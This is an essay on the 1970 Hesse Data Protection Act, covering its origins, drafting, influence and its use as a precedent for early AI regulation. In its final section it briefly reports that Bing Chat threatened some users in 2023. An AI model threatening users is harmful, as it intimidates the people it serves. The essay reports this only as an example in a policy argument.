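# The 1970 Hesse Data Protection Act as a precedent for regulating a technology early

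## Why did Hesse pass a data protection law in 1970?

The Hesse Data Protection Act (Hessisches Datenschutzgesetz) of 7 October 1970 set rules for the data that state and municipal authorities in the West German state of Hesse processed by computer. It also created an independent Data Protection Commissioner to monitor whether the authorities followed those rules. *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2023), the present commissioner's edition of the statute now in force, describes the 1970 Act as the first data protection law in the world. It also mentions that the commissioner had to look for shifts of power between the state's constitutional bodies.

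The duty makes sense given how broadly people used the term "data protection" (Datenschutz) at the time. It now mostly means protecting people whose data somebody else processes, but in the 1970 Act it covered the stored data themselves, the people they described, and the balance of power between public bodies such as parliament and government. The state government said it wanted to forestall harm, which makes the Act an early case of anticipatory regulation, in which a legislature adopts binding rules because it foresees a harm that nobody has yet shown to occur.

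### Paper files and the plan to link them

Computers in the 1960s were mainframes, which filled a room and cost far too much for a single registry office to own. In *Schlusswort* (2022), a speech he gave as Hesse's data protection commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel recalled that the first commissioner, Willi Birkelbach, had to supervise machine rooms, punched cards and magnetic tapes. Much of what officials knew about people was still on paper, in each office's own card files. Birkelbach wrote in his first annual report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1972), that each branch of the administration collected what it needed without consulting the others, so a citizen's name, address, date of birth and marital status were recorded in well over 100 different card files.

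Administrators saw this as waste. They wanted to fix it with an integrated information system, in which one authority could search and combine linked files from several authorities. The administration would store the basic details once, and every authorised office could retrieve them and join them to other records.

Birkelbach pointed out that the waste had also protected people. A citizen who gave information to a local office could roughly tell where it would go, and the division of the administration into departments made it harder for the state to become all-knowing. A linked system would remove both safeguards, since many offices could reach the same record over long distances and the citizen would not learn which ones had, or why. Secrecy rules already existed in the civil and criminal codes, in tax and statistics law, and in the duties of civil servants, but Birkelbach thought they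 were too patchy and had not kept up with the technology.

*National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), a comparative study of the Hessian, Swedish and French laws, traces the wish for linked files to the Greater Hesse Plan (Großer Hessenplan) of 1965, after which the state began collecting data on a large scale to support long-term economic and social policy. The historian Larry Frohman writes in *Population Registration, Social Planning, and the Discourse on Privacy Protection* (2015) that West Germans in the early Cold War had associated economic planning with Nazism and the socialist East, but that this changed in the later 1960s, when politicians came to believe they could forecast and steer the future. Forecasting required data, which came largely from the people who received the state's services.

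On 16 December 1969 the state parliament (Landtag) passed a law setting up a central computing office, the Hessische Zentrale für Datenverarbeitung (HZD), and regional computing centres for the municipalities (five, by Roßnagel's count). The government planned to use them to computerise the state's administration comprehensively by 1980, according to Jörg Pohle's *Zu den gesellschaftlichen Auswirkungen zunehmender Verdatung und Automation*. Pohle quotes a volume that the HZD published in 1970 as part of this planning. In its foreword Albert Osswald, the Social Democratic premier, declared that governing would become inseparable from information systems and data banks.

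By the end of 1971, according to Birkelbach, computers handled 157 administrative tasks in the state fully and another 87 in part, and the administration planned to add roughly 250 more. The tasks ranged from residents' registration, finance and personnel to health, schools, policing and forestry. Nearly all of it was bulk routine work, such as calculating salaries, pensions and tax bills. These figures date from more than a year after the Act, so automation was presumably less advanced when the state parliament voted. Even in 1971, the linking of files, which was what worried people, was only beginning or in preparation, so Hesse legislated when computers were already in use but before the system it feared existed.

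### From promise to statute

The law of December 1969 did almost nothing about these risks. Spiros Simitis, a Frankfurt law professor who was Hesse's data protection commissioner from 1975 to 1991, discussed the law in a speech for the Act's twentieth anniversary, printed in the *Neunzehnter Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1991). He found only one relevant provision, section 5, which left control over data with whichever body had commissioned the processing. This settled which office had authority over the data but did not protect the people in the files. This gap was the opposition's main criticism. The government did not deny it, but answered that data protection needed its own law.

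The Hesse government introduced the bill on 25 June 1970. In its written reasons, which Birkelbach quotes, it said it was taking the initiative to prevent harmful effects of electronic data processing in government and administration. It named three aims: to protect citizens' privacy, to guard stored data against unauthorised access, and to give the state parliament, district assemblies and municipal councils access to the information in the computers. Specialists would now class the second aim as data security (Datensicherung), the technical and organisational measures that protect data from intrusion, alteration, theft or loss.

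Premier Osswald presented the bill himself at its first reading on 8 July 1970. Simitis describes a short debate with little conflict, on an ordinary sitting day when members also discussed the professional title of engineer and the expenses of honorary mayors. Osswald told members that the bill had no parallel in West Germany or abroad. He acknowledged that later developments might force a revision, but argued that this was no reason to put off what could already be done.

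Members did disagree about how much to fear information systems. Gottfried Milde, speaking for the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU), asked them to take George Orwell's Big Brother seriously, because an information system tends to develop by a law of its own. A Social Democrat named Best called this "apocalyptic visions". He was more concerned with overcoming the psychological barrier to more computing and to a central identification number for every citizen. At least one member of the governing party, then, wanted to make people comfortable with computers, and a protective law would have served that purpose too. This does not fit easily with the usual view of the Act as a restraint on computing.

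The opposition objected mainly to the bill's plan for the new commissioner, whom the premier would appoint and who would report to the government. The CDU wanted parliament to choose the commissioner and receive the reports. It got most of what it wanted in committee. The state parliament would elect the commissioner, parliamentary groups and local councils could ask for an inquiry when the administration failed to answer a request for information, and the government could no longer refuse parliament data simply by citing the public interest.

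Simitis dates the bill's second and third readings to 30 September 1970 and reports that the Social Democrats, the CDU and the liberal FDP voted in favour, while the far-right NPD abstained. Roßnagel places the vote in October, but Simitis's date is the better one because the statute is dated 7 October and parliament must have voted before then. The law took effect on 13 October, as the data protection commissioner of neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate notes in *Gratulation nach Hessen* (2020).

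### What moved the legislators

Evidence from 1970 best supports the explanation that the Act was a counterweight to an administration that computers were about to strengthen. Part of the worry was that parliament would lose power. Suppose a ministry defends a hospital plan with projections from linked files that only its own staff can query. Members of parliament can vote against the plan but cannot check it, and over the years their control of the government becomes a formality. The third aim in the government's written reasons addresses this problem, as do the commissioner's duty to watch the balance of power and the changes the opposition won in committee. Pohle also cites the 1970 planning volume, in which the government promised to counter the danger of "technocratic" forms of rule.

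The volume that Pohle cites is poor evidence that the government's doubts came before the computing programme. It is dated 1970 and carries the name of the HZD, the office created by the December 1969 law, so it shows what the government thought around the time of the bill. This slightly weakens Simitis's account, in which the plan's warnings came first and the December 1969 law then failed to act on them.

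Later accounts tend to shift the emphasis from parliament to the individual. In his 1995 talk *Über die absehbare Zukunft des Datenschutzes*, Winfried Hassemer, then commissioner, explained the Act as a way to strengthen citizens to match the growing power of the state, and described data protection as a defensive right against a government eager for information. Privacy was the first of the three official aims, but his explanation leaves out the access rights of parliaments. Simitis goes further in his report, saying that the legislators of 1970 concentrated solely on personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. But Birkelbach, writing less than two years after the vote, described the law as covering all data that the authorities stored for machine processing. His account deserves more weight on what people intended in 1970 because it is earlier.

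Frohman proposes a more specific trigger, the population registration law that the federal government was preparing in order to automate the local registers of residents and link them into a national system. Several states had similar projects. In his view, these plans directly provoked the political fight over privacy and the first laws to protect it. Some evidence from Hesse at the time supports this. Osswald wrote in his foreword that the state was already equipped for a uniform national identification number, and Best raised the same number in the July debate. Such a number makes linking easy, because a clerk can match a tax file to a health file without guessing whether two people of the same name are one person. Both men, however, favoured the number. The registration plans gave critics something concrete to fear, and probably made a protective law more urgent for a government that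 wanted the number.

The influence of the United States is harder to establish. Americans had argued in the mid-1960s over a proposed national data centre that would have pooled the records of federal agencies, and the controversy produced a large literature on privacy and computers. German lawyers certainly read that literature, but it is unclear when, or whether anyone in Wiesbaden, the state capital, drew on it for the bill. The federal government commissioned a systematic study of American and British sources, but according to the Bundestag's *Drucksache VI/3826* the work ran from November 1970 to September 1971, after Hesse had legislated. The study therefore cannot have influenced the Hesse law, though the drafters could have read American work privately before then. Pohle doubts that the American debate was the only trigger in Germany, or even the main one.

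He points instead to German arguments about automating law and administration. Some of the works he lists are early enough to have influenced the Act, one by Hans Peter Bull from 1964 and one by Simitis from 1967. The writings he cites on shifts of power between the branches of government date from 1972, and those on linked public and private systems from 1971, so they are only evidence of a discussion that the Act had already joined or helped to start. There is better evidence that the concern was shared across Germany, because people in other states were working on the same problem without waiting for Hesse's example. Birkelbach records that the data centre of Schleswig-Holstein issued staff rules on data protection in February 1970, and that the CDU in Rhineland-Palatinate introduced a data protection bill on 7 October 1970, the same date as the Hessian statute.

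A July 1969 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court may have shaped the bill, but the surviving evidence links it only to how the Act was interpreted. The case concerned the microcensus, a compulsory sample survey of households. The court held that the state would violate human dignity if it could forcibly register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even in anonymous statistics, but that citizens must put up with some official questions, as in a census, because the state needs the answers for planning. Any government lawyer who drafted a bill on personal records a year later had good reason to know the ruling, yet the government did not mention it in its three aims. Birkelbach quoted the judgment at length in his 1972 chapter on why data protection is necessary, where he used it to work out what the Act ought to protect.

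There is even less evidence that the memory of Nazi registration led to the Act. Frohman notes that historians have studied German population registration mainly in connection with National Socialism and the Holocaust, but he explains the first privacy laws through the reform and registration plans of the late 1960s. In the speeches that Simitis quotes from the July debate, the image of total surveillance comes from Orwell, and no speaker mentions the Nazi period. The memory may well have played a part anyway, because the Nazi state had used population records to persecute people and many legislators of 1970 had lived under it. Simitis also chose which passages to quote, and people do not always name what frightens them. But these sources do not document that memory as the reason for the Act.

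None of these pressures was unique to Hesse. Simitis notes that integrated data processing and a personal number were common demands far beyond the state. But by the end of 1969, Hesse had a computing law, a government with a public timetable for automation, and an opposition that had won a promise of a second law. That combination probably explains the timing better than any of the broader ideas.

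### Who wrote the bill

Later tributes often link Simitis to the Act, but they describe his role differently. The strongest claim is in the 2023 death notice from the state's parliament and government (the Hessischer Landtag and the Hessische Landesregierung), which calls him the author of the first Act. *Nachruf auf Spiros Simitis* (2023), from the Datenschutzkonferenz of Germany's data protection authorities, credits him only with supporting the drafting. Constanze Kleis's magazine portrait, *Spiros Simitis* (1992), says he had a decisive influence on the text, but places this among his achievements as commissioner, a post he took up five years after the vote.

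In the older sources, Simitis is not credited with writing the bill. Birkelbach attributed it to the state government and named no drafter, although he repeatedly quoted Simitis as a scholar, including a 1971 article in which Simitis argued that safeguards must never be mere reactions to bitter experience. When Simitis recounted the bill's passage in 1990, with Osswald in the audience, he credited the government and parliament and mentioned no part of his own. These omissions prove little, since official reports seldom thank advisers and speakers can be modest. But the death notice, published 53 years after the law passed, is also weak evidence. It carries the names of the parliament's president and the premier but gives no support for its claim. Simitis very likely advised on the bill, but it has not been established who wrote the text.

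Birkelbach, not Simitis, was the first to apply the law. The state parliament elected him on 8 June 1971, on the government's proposal, and he took office the same day. Simitis succeeded him in 1975 and stayed for sixteen years. He became the public face of data protection in that time, which may be why people also associate him with its beginning.

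## How did the law spread, and how much was due to Hesse?

Sweden passed a national Data Act on 11 May 1973, and Rhineland-Palatinate became the second German state with a data protection law on 24 January 1974. The West German federal act is dated 27 January 1977 and the French law 6 January 1978. In January 1981, little more than ten years after the Hesse Act, the Council of Europe, a body separate from today's European Union, opened Convention 108 for signature. It was the first binding international treaty on data protection. In 1995 the European Community adopted a directive that obliged its members to harmonise their laws. The EU replaced it in 2016 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state.

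By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf (2025) in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted their first such law since 1973, and the average since 2020 is 5.4. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey give a lower figure in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. They count laws in effect, while Greenleaf counts laws once they are enacted, which may explain part of the gap.

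These dates don't show that Hesse caused the later laws. Several legislatures were dealing with the same computer technology at the same time, and some would probably have acted without Hesse's example.

### In what sense Hesse was first

Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, calls the Swedish statute the world's first data act, and Greenleaf begins his count with it. It was the first national law, but the German state of Hesse had legislated two and a half years earlier.

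The idea was older than either statute. Birkelbach reported in 1972 that members of parliament in Britain and the Canadian province of Ontario had introduced bills with the same content in 1969. The bills covered both public and private data banks. They provided for a register of data banks, a log of every retrieval of personal data, and rights for people to see and correct their records. These provisions went well beyond what Hesse enacted a year later, but neither bill passed.

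The United States passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970, less than three weeks after Hesse passed its law. The American act let people find out what a credit agency had stored about them and who had received it in the previous six months. If they disputed an entry, the agency had to investigate. The Hesse Act gave people a right to have their records corrected but no right to see them. However, the American act covered only one kind of business and set up no new supervisor.

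Hesse's claim to be first holds if it is stated narrowly. Hesse was the first jurisdiction to enact a general law on computer processing across a whole public administration, and the first to appoint an independent officer to oversee it. Birkelbach wrote in March 1972 that the law was still the only comprehensive model in force anywhere, though only for the public sector.

### What the other German states took

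The best proof of influence would be a later text that repeats the wording of Hesse's Data Protection Act. Birkelbach documented a case of copying, but from an earlier Hessian law. He reported that Baden-Württemberg's statute for its own computing centre, passed on 17 November 1970, took its data provisions from section 5 of Hesse's computing law of December 1969, which Simitis later found inadequate. Hesse had enacted the stronger Data Protection Act six weeks before Baden-Württemberg passed its statute.

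Other early measures came too soon to have been based on the finished Act. Bavaria's computing law is dated 12 October 1970, five days after Hesse's statute, and it also gave parliament access to stored planning data. The Christian Democrats in Rhineland-Palatinate introduced their bill on the same day as the Hessian statute. These dates suggest that the states worked independently but do not prove it, because Hesse's bill had been public since June and politicians in both other states could have read it.

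If the Rhineland-Palatinate bill was based on Hesse's, its drafters changed most of it. The bill gave people a right to see their data and made offences punishable by up to two years in prison. Instead of a single commissioner, it had a committee of three members of parliament and two officials or judges, which would deal only with the protection of individuals.

A CDU bill of June 1971 in North Rhine-Westphalia was very probably based on the Hesse Act. It contained nearly all the tasks that Hesse had given its commissioner, including watching whether computers shift power from parliament to government. Few drafters would think of giving a data protection body that task, so it is better evidence of borrowing than secrecy rules or fines, which any drafter might include. The bill also added a public register of data banks and let the supervisory committee demand the deletion of data. However,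 the state did not pass a data protection law until 1978, and by then there was a federal model to follow.

That federal model had its own origins. According to *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977* (Riccardi, 1983), the Bundestag called for general rules on data processing on 28 March 1969, and the federal government promised a bill on 5 October 1970, two days before the date of Hesse's statute. The bill reached parliament only in 1973 and then went through two public hearings and several rounds of amendment. The resulting act covered private firms as well as federal authorities. Unlike Hesse's 1970 Act, it had a general ban on processing personal data, with exceptions where a legal rule allowed it or the person had consented, normally in writing.

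Many German states had been waiting for the federal act. Riccardi found that they generally patterned their own laws on it afterwards, and Lower Saxony repeated some of its wording. From 1977, data protection law therefore spread among the states mainly through the federal act, and any influence Hesse had on most of them was indirect.

### Sweden and France

Sweden reached its law by a different route. In October 1970, the month Hesse's Act took effect, Swedes had to return the forms for a population and housing census. The questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965, but this time there was an outcry. Ilshammar attributes the outcry to worries that had built up over several years. Every Swede had a personal number that made files easy to link, and the national statistics office sold personal data to companies, which the Swedish principle of public access to official documents allowed.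 Critics also drew on an American debate, especially Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967).

The legislators' solution also looked different from Hesse's. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of personal data, whether an authority or a company, needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board. Hesse required no licences, and its commissioner could not forbid anything.

In France, members of the National Assembly proposed a supervisory committee and a special computer tribunal at the end of 1970, but the proposals failed. In 1974, *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link government files through a national identity number, and the scandal led to the law of 1978. The law's main institution was a national commission, the CNIL.

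| Law | Sectors covered | Licensing or registration | Right to see one's data | Supervisor's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | State and municipal authorities | None | No, only correction | Commissioner could demand information, report and recommend |
| Sweden, 1973 | Public and private | Licence for computerised personal registers | Yes | Board granted licences, set conditions and inspected |
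| West Germany, 1977 | Federal authorities and private firms; state authorities where state law left a gap | Register of federal authorities' files; notification by firms processing data for others | Yes, with exceptions | Federal commissioner could object and recommend; state authorities oversaw firms |
| France, 1978 | Public and private | Commission's opinion before public projects; declaration by private bodies | Yes | Commission could issue rules, inspect and warn |

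Hesse differs from the others in most columns of the table. Its law had the narrowest scope and the weakest individual rights, and only the federal commissioner had powers as limited as the Hessian commissioner's. Drafters in Stockholm or Paris who wanted to control private data banks would have found little to copy in the Hessian text.

### Which ideas lasted

The independent supervisor is the part of the law most likely to owe something to Hesse. In 1972 it was still undecided whether the federal law would include one. A draft in the federal interior ministry ruled out new supervisory bodies, and a rival bill from members of the Bundestag would have given the job to a federal minister. Birkelbach objected that a minister would partly be supervising himself. The act of 1977 created a federal commissioner. The first was Hans Peter Bull, who had contributed to the German debate before the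 Hesse Act with a work of 1964. Hesse probably had some influence on the decision, because it had the only working example in the country when the Bundestag began work on the bill, and its commissioner had been publishing reports since 1972.

Independent oversight was older than Hesse's law, though. Birkelbach defended the office by pointing to the Scandinavian ombudsmen and the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces. The institution also spread unevenly. Convention 108 did not originally require an independent supervisor. The EU made one compulsory in its 1995 directive, and the Council of Europe added that requirement in a 2001 protocol. The GDPR also obliges each authority to publish an annual report, as Hesse's commissioner had to do from the start.

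The requirement to correct wrong data also lasted, but Hesse deserves less credit for it because the British and Ontario bills of 1969 already included it.

Few later legislators adopted the Act's provisions on parliament's right to information and on monitoring the separation of powers. Within eighteen months of the Act, Birkelbach wrote that drafters elsewhere were narrowing their attention to individual rights, partly because threats to privacy are easier to grasp. He thought the deeper reason was that political thinking still followed the older liberal model, in which law protects the individual from power and maintaining democratic institutions comes second. He considered this short-sighted, because individual freedoms would not survive for long if political decisions lost their democratic character.

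The term "data protection" may be the most visible trace of the Hesse Act. González Fuster (2014), in *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre*, notes that the first laws used different labels. Hesse's was about *Datenschutz* (data protection), while Sweden's was called the "Data Act". The German term became the usual one in Europe. Bygrave (2010), in *Privacy and Data Protection in an International Perspective*, observes that Europeans tend to speak of data protection and people elsewhere of privacy or data privacy. However, the Act defined the term more broadly than people use it today. An article co-written by the German jurist Ulrich Seidel credits him with defining data protection, before the Act, as the protection of privacy for personal data in general. Seidel is not a neutral source on whether he came first, but his definition is closer to today's usage than the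 Act's.

### The number that Germany did not introduce

While the states were drafting their laws, the federal government was still pursuing the national identification number that Hesse's premier had favoured. Its population registration bill provided for the number, termed a *Personenkennzeichen*, along with safeguards. Under the bill, people could see and correct their entries in the register, and the system had to log what data other authorities retrieved directly and when.

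Frohman describes a Nazi precedent for the idea, a wartime plan in Albert Speer's armaments ministry to number every resident of the Reich so that officials could track workers with punched cards. He warns against treating such techniques as uniquely Nazi, since other states at war also registered their populations. But when West Germans argued about registration, they referred mainly to the Third Reich.

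The police and intelligence agencies made matters worse by planning to access the population registers through a national police information system that started in November 1972. Frohman writes that many people concluded that a system politicians had presented as a tool of social reform would really serve repression.

In 1976 the Bundestag's Interior Committee still proposed a uniform personal number, but the Legal Committee called it "unacceptable", as Riccardi records, and the plan collapsed. The legal objection can be inferred from the Constitutional Court's microcensus ruling of 1969, which forbade the state to catalogue a person's whole personality. One number in every file would give officials the means to do that, whatever they intended at first. In 1983 the court described a uniform number as a decisive step towards such cataloguing.

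Hesse's Act had little to do with the defeat of the national identification number, which federal legislators stopped on constitutional grounds. The defeat lasted until 2021, when the Bundestag made the existing tax number a common identifier for dozens of public registers.

### Hesse rewrites its own law

When Hesse replaced its 1970 act, it followed federal law. The new *Hessisches Datenschutzgesetz* (1978), dated 31 January 1978, adopted the federal act's general ban on processing without a legal basis or consent. For the first time, people in Hesse could ask what the authorities had stored about them, though not in the files of the police, the prosecutors or the domestic intelligence service. They could also have data blocked or deleted and claim up to 250,000 marks in damages.

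The law did keep provisions that others had dropped. Section 1 made it the law's purpose not only to protect citizens but also to protect the constitutional separation of powers from changes caused by automated processing. Computing centres still had to answer questions from parliament and its political groups, as long as the answers contained no personal data.

The 1978 law was soon out of date as well, for technical reasons that the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger explained in *Generational Development of Data Protection in Europe*, a chapter from the late 1990s. He sorted European data protection laws into four generations. The first includes the Acts of Hesse and Sweden and the German federal act. Their drafters expected a few enormous central data banks, so they regulated the machines and the procedures around them. This made sense while computers were rare, because an official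 could visit the computing centre, see what ran there and check who had access.

That assumption failed once smaller, cheaper computers spread to thousands of offices and firms, because no authority could examine every system. The second generation of laws, to which Mayer-Schönberger assigned the French law, relied more on rights that individuals could exercise themselves. The third gave people a say at every stage of processing, where earlier laws had often let them only consent or refuse once. In the fourth, which includes the EU directive of 1995, legislators accepted that individuals seldom bargain with large organisations as equals. They therefore removed some choices from individuals, for example by restricting the use of sensitive data, and added rules for particular sectors.

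The statutes overlap more than this scheme suggests. The federal act of 1977 belongs to his first generation but already relied on consent and access rights, and France kept a form of prior control. But the scheme explains well why early legislators defined the scope of their laws in ways that aged badly. The federal act and Hesse's 1978 Act both applied to data in a "file" (*Datei*), meaning a uniform collection that a user could sort by one set of features and rearrange by another. German commentators disagreed over whether a collection needed two such features or four. A damaging note about a welfare claimant fell under the Act if it was in a sortable computer file, but usually not if it was in an ordinary paper folder.

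By January 1984 Simitis, then Hesse's data protection commissioner, thought that definitions based on files and separate phases of processing were obsolete. In the *Zwölfter Tätigkeitsbericht des Hessischen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (1984) he pointed out that they did not fit decentralised processing, interactive systems or cards with built-in chips.

He had a stronger reason to demand new laws, because on 15 December 1983 the Constitutional Court had stopped the federal census in its planned form. The questionnaire was milder than earlier ones, but Simitis thought people were alarmed because everyone had to answer and the state might link the answers with all the other data it held. The census law did allow local authorities to use individual answers for administration. Simitis had warned a Bundestag committee in 1979 against combining statistics and administration in this way, without effect.

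The court held it unconstitutional. It derived a right to informational self-determination from the general right of personality. Under this right, people decide in principle whether their data is disclosed and how it is used. The state may restrict the right only through a statute that clearly states the purpose, and it must then keep to that purpose. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop using their other basic rights.

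The judgment gave data protection a constitutional basis that no parliament could remove by ordinary law. Simitis read it as binding on the police and intelligence services too, and as requiring independent supervision. On his reading, German legislators now had to provide the kind of office that Hesse had created by choice. The court also spoke of an "informational separation of powers". The phrase recalls Hesse's earlier concern with parliament's access to government data, but the court meant keeping a city's statistics separate from the rest of its administration.

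Simitis urged the states not to wait for the federal government in Bonn, and Hesse passed its third data protection act on 11 November 1986. The act named individuals' right to decide about their personal data as its first aim and extended protection to paper records. It kept the separation of powers as its second aim, though most other legislators had long since lost interest in it.

Revision has continued at every level since then. Albers (2014) argues in *Realizing the Complexity of Data Protection* that outdated concepts from the field's beginnings still shape the core of the legal framework, so successive rewrites may have changed less than the term "generations" implies. The European Commission has now proposed significant reforms to the GDPR, according to the IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. Greenleaf (2025), surveying 2023 and 2024 in *Global data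 privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that changes to existing laws matter more than new laws.

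## Is the Act a good precedent for regulating before damage is shown?

The fullest arguments for Hesse's early law date from the two years after the vote, so they are better evidence of how people defended the Act than of why legislators passed it. In a 1971 article, Simitis warned against safeguards that merely react to bitter experience and demanded that rules accompany every electronic data bank from the start. Birkelbach quoted the demand.

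According to Birkelbach, the legislators of 1970 preferred passing an incomplete law immediately to passing a perfect one too late. He went further, arguing that the administration should shelve any computer project whose data it could not afford to protect, although the Act gave him no power to stop one. He ended his 1972 report by warning against the widespread view that legislators should wait and see how computer systems developed. He wrote that every delay made it more likely that the law would have to adapt to the computers.

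### How installed computers narrow a parliament's choices

Birkelbach was warning about lock-in, in which the money spent on a technology and the working habits formed around it make it costly to change. A government buys machines and programs, and its offices reorganise their work around them. If parliament later wants different rules, the administration must rewrite the programs and retrain its staff while relying on the system daily. By 1972, Birkelbach noted, officials could hardly calculate index-linked pensions without a computer. Parliament keeps its legal power to demand changes, but few members will vote for one that might delay pensions. Birkelbach expected late changes to be very expensive or impossible.

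Two projects of the time illustrate what he meant. The central computing office had just presented its first concept for HEPAS, a planning system that would draw on the administration's files and simulate the effects of alternative policies. Everything about it was still undecided, but working groups had started on the details, so Birkelbach told parliament that now was a good time to state its own needs. The police were building an information system with about 30 terminals, due to start in 1973. Officers would be able to store labels such as "violent", "mentally ill" or "malingerer" alongside a person's offences. Birkelbach wanted the system to record every query so that investigators could trace improper ones. The police could have added such a log later, but it would not have covered earlier queries.

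The argument for regulating early is stronger for technical design than for legal rights. Hesse gave people the right to see their data in 1978, after its computing centres had been running for years, and as far as the record shows, this was not ruinous. Birkelbach was probably right that delay makes changes harder, but he overstated the extent to which it rules them out.

### Collingridge's dilemma

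The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Birkelbach had made this second point eight years earlier. The first point counts against legislating early, because legislators then have to act when they know least.

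Birkelbach thought the dangers were already clear in 1972. He pointed to neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate, where 16 state authorities and three municipalities shared a residents' information system with remote access. He had a good case on the dangers to individuals, because the linking of data he feared had begun there.

He was less sure about parliament. He predicted that computer-aided planning would make the government's plans very hard for members to criticise, but he conceded that it might instead make political debate livelier, because the new methods required planners to state their aims openly. Nobody in 1972 had enough experience to say which effect would be stronger. He also found little evidence so far for the common belief that computers centralise power.

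The forecast was also wrong about who would hold the data. In his 1995 talk, Hassemer said that the legislators of the 1970s had been wrong. They had prepared for central processing by the state, but by 1995 most of the machines were in private hands, and the new services tempted people to hand over their data, which the state had obliged them to do. Even a perfect forecast, however, would not have given Hesse the power to cover private firms effectively. Birkelbach explained that Hesse left them out because its rules might have conflicted with federal law, and because firms could easily have avoided the rules by going outside the state.

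Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer choices whose mistakes they can notice quickly and correct cheaply. The Act did well on cost. Hesse expected to spend about 80 million marks a year on integrated data processing, and Birkelbach calculated that the larger office he wanted would cost a fraction of one per cent of that. If the fears had proved groundless, the state would have wasted very little money.

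But a law can also stay in force after it stops being useful, as the public register of data banks shows. The 1970 Act did not require a register. In 1972 Birkelbach called one a core demand of data protection, while admitting that nobody had yet run one and that its costs and benefits could only be guessed. Hesse later made a central register compulsory. By 1995 Hassemer wanted to abolish it in that form, since practically nobody was interested in it, probably because nobody knew it existed.

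### Did the law come before the harm?

The Act came before the harm that legislators feared most, since the authorities had still linked few of their files in 1972. Birkelbach saw no current threat to citizens' rights or to the balance of power, and he thought the older local controls still gave tolerable protection. But he urged the authorities not to wait for a first abuse to alert them to the danger.

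Birkelbach reported no direct violations of the Act, but he wrote that officials often disregarded the principle that they should pass on data only without identifying details. For example, state statistical offices lent their municipal counterparts divorce records that gave the couple's religion and place of residence, the legal ground for the divorce and the court's file number. If such ordinary breaches of confidence count as damage, some damage was already occurring when the Act was new. Private firms were also increasingly worried about computer crime, although Birkelbach knew of no cases in the public administration.

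No citizen used the right to appeal to the commissioner during the months covered by his first report. This may be because the law prevented abuse, because there was little risk to begin with, or because abuses went unnoticed.

There is little evidence that the Act prevented damage. Birkelbach had been in office for less than ten months, and some authorities had only instructed their staff about the Act. In one case that does look like prevention, church organisations asked a municipality for continuous updates from its register of residents, including data on people who did not belong to a church, and the administration refused. But it refused without a ruling from Birkelbach, who only noted that data protection principles would have led to the same result.

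A low risk is consistent with his judgement that the threat was not yet current, but it is weak evidence about the risk once the administration had linked its files.

There is also direct evidence that problems could go undetected. Birkelbach wrote that because the Act gave people no right to see their data, they would learn of errors more or less by chance. When the government surveyed its authorities for him, only 216 of about 1,200 municipalities reported. Many small ones had no computers and did not need to reply, but some larger towns that very probably had them did not reply either. The university in Marburg sent nothing, although the minister asked several times. Roßnagel recalled that the commissioner's staff was two officials and a typist. An office of that size could easily have missed abuses.

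Low risk and weak detection therefore explain the quiet first year in Hesse better than prevention does, and both may be true. Prevention may have mattered more in later years. Measuring its effect would require a similar state with the same computers and no commissioner, but probably nobody in such a state would have been counting abuses. Advocates of early regulation cannot cite Hesse's first year as proof that early regulation works.

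### Hesse and the dispute over evidence for AI rules

Writers on AI governance seem to make little use of Hesse as a precedent. Roßnagel came closest in his 2022 speech, when he said that the first Act's aim of protecting freedom and democracy by keeping information technology within bounds still holds in a world of artificial intelligence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* traces data protection law to worries in the 1960s and 1970s about automation and future "thinking machines", and suggests that AI law could be the next generation of data protection law. Fortune (2019) expected German proposals for AI rules to spread through the EU as German privacy rules had. These writers appeal to the data protection tradition in general, a much looser comparison than one with the 1970 Act.

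Hesse is more useful on the narrower question of how much evidence legislators need before they act. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. He argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but object that setting too high a standard for evidence can prevent it from ever being produced.

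One reason Casper and colleagues give is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a record of success can mislead them. Before the Challenger disaster, nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should help people find and study risks.

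The Hesse Act is a fairly good precedent for regulating before damage is shown. Through the commissioner's first survey, the state began to learn which of its authorities used computers and what they stored. Birkelbach then asked for opinion surveys and cost studies, because legislators did not know how many citizens would ask to see their data or what it would cost to log every query. He could also explain why the lack of complaints proved so little. Citizens had no reliable way to discover what had gone wrong, so a government that waited for complaints before appointing a commissioner might have waited a long time.

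On the other side of the dispute, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors reasonably ask for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal" in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). Casper and colleagues find the article's proposals too vague and object that it did not disclose five authors' industry ties. The distinction between more and less committal policy is still useful. The Hesse Act committed the state to very little, because it had no licences or bans and its supervisor could only ask questions and make recommendations. It would probably have met even this standard.

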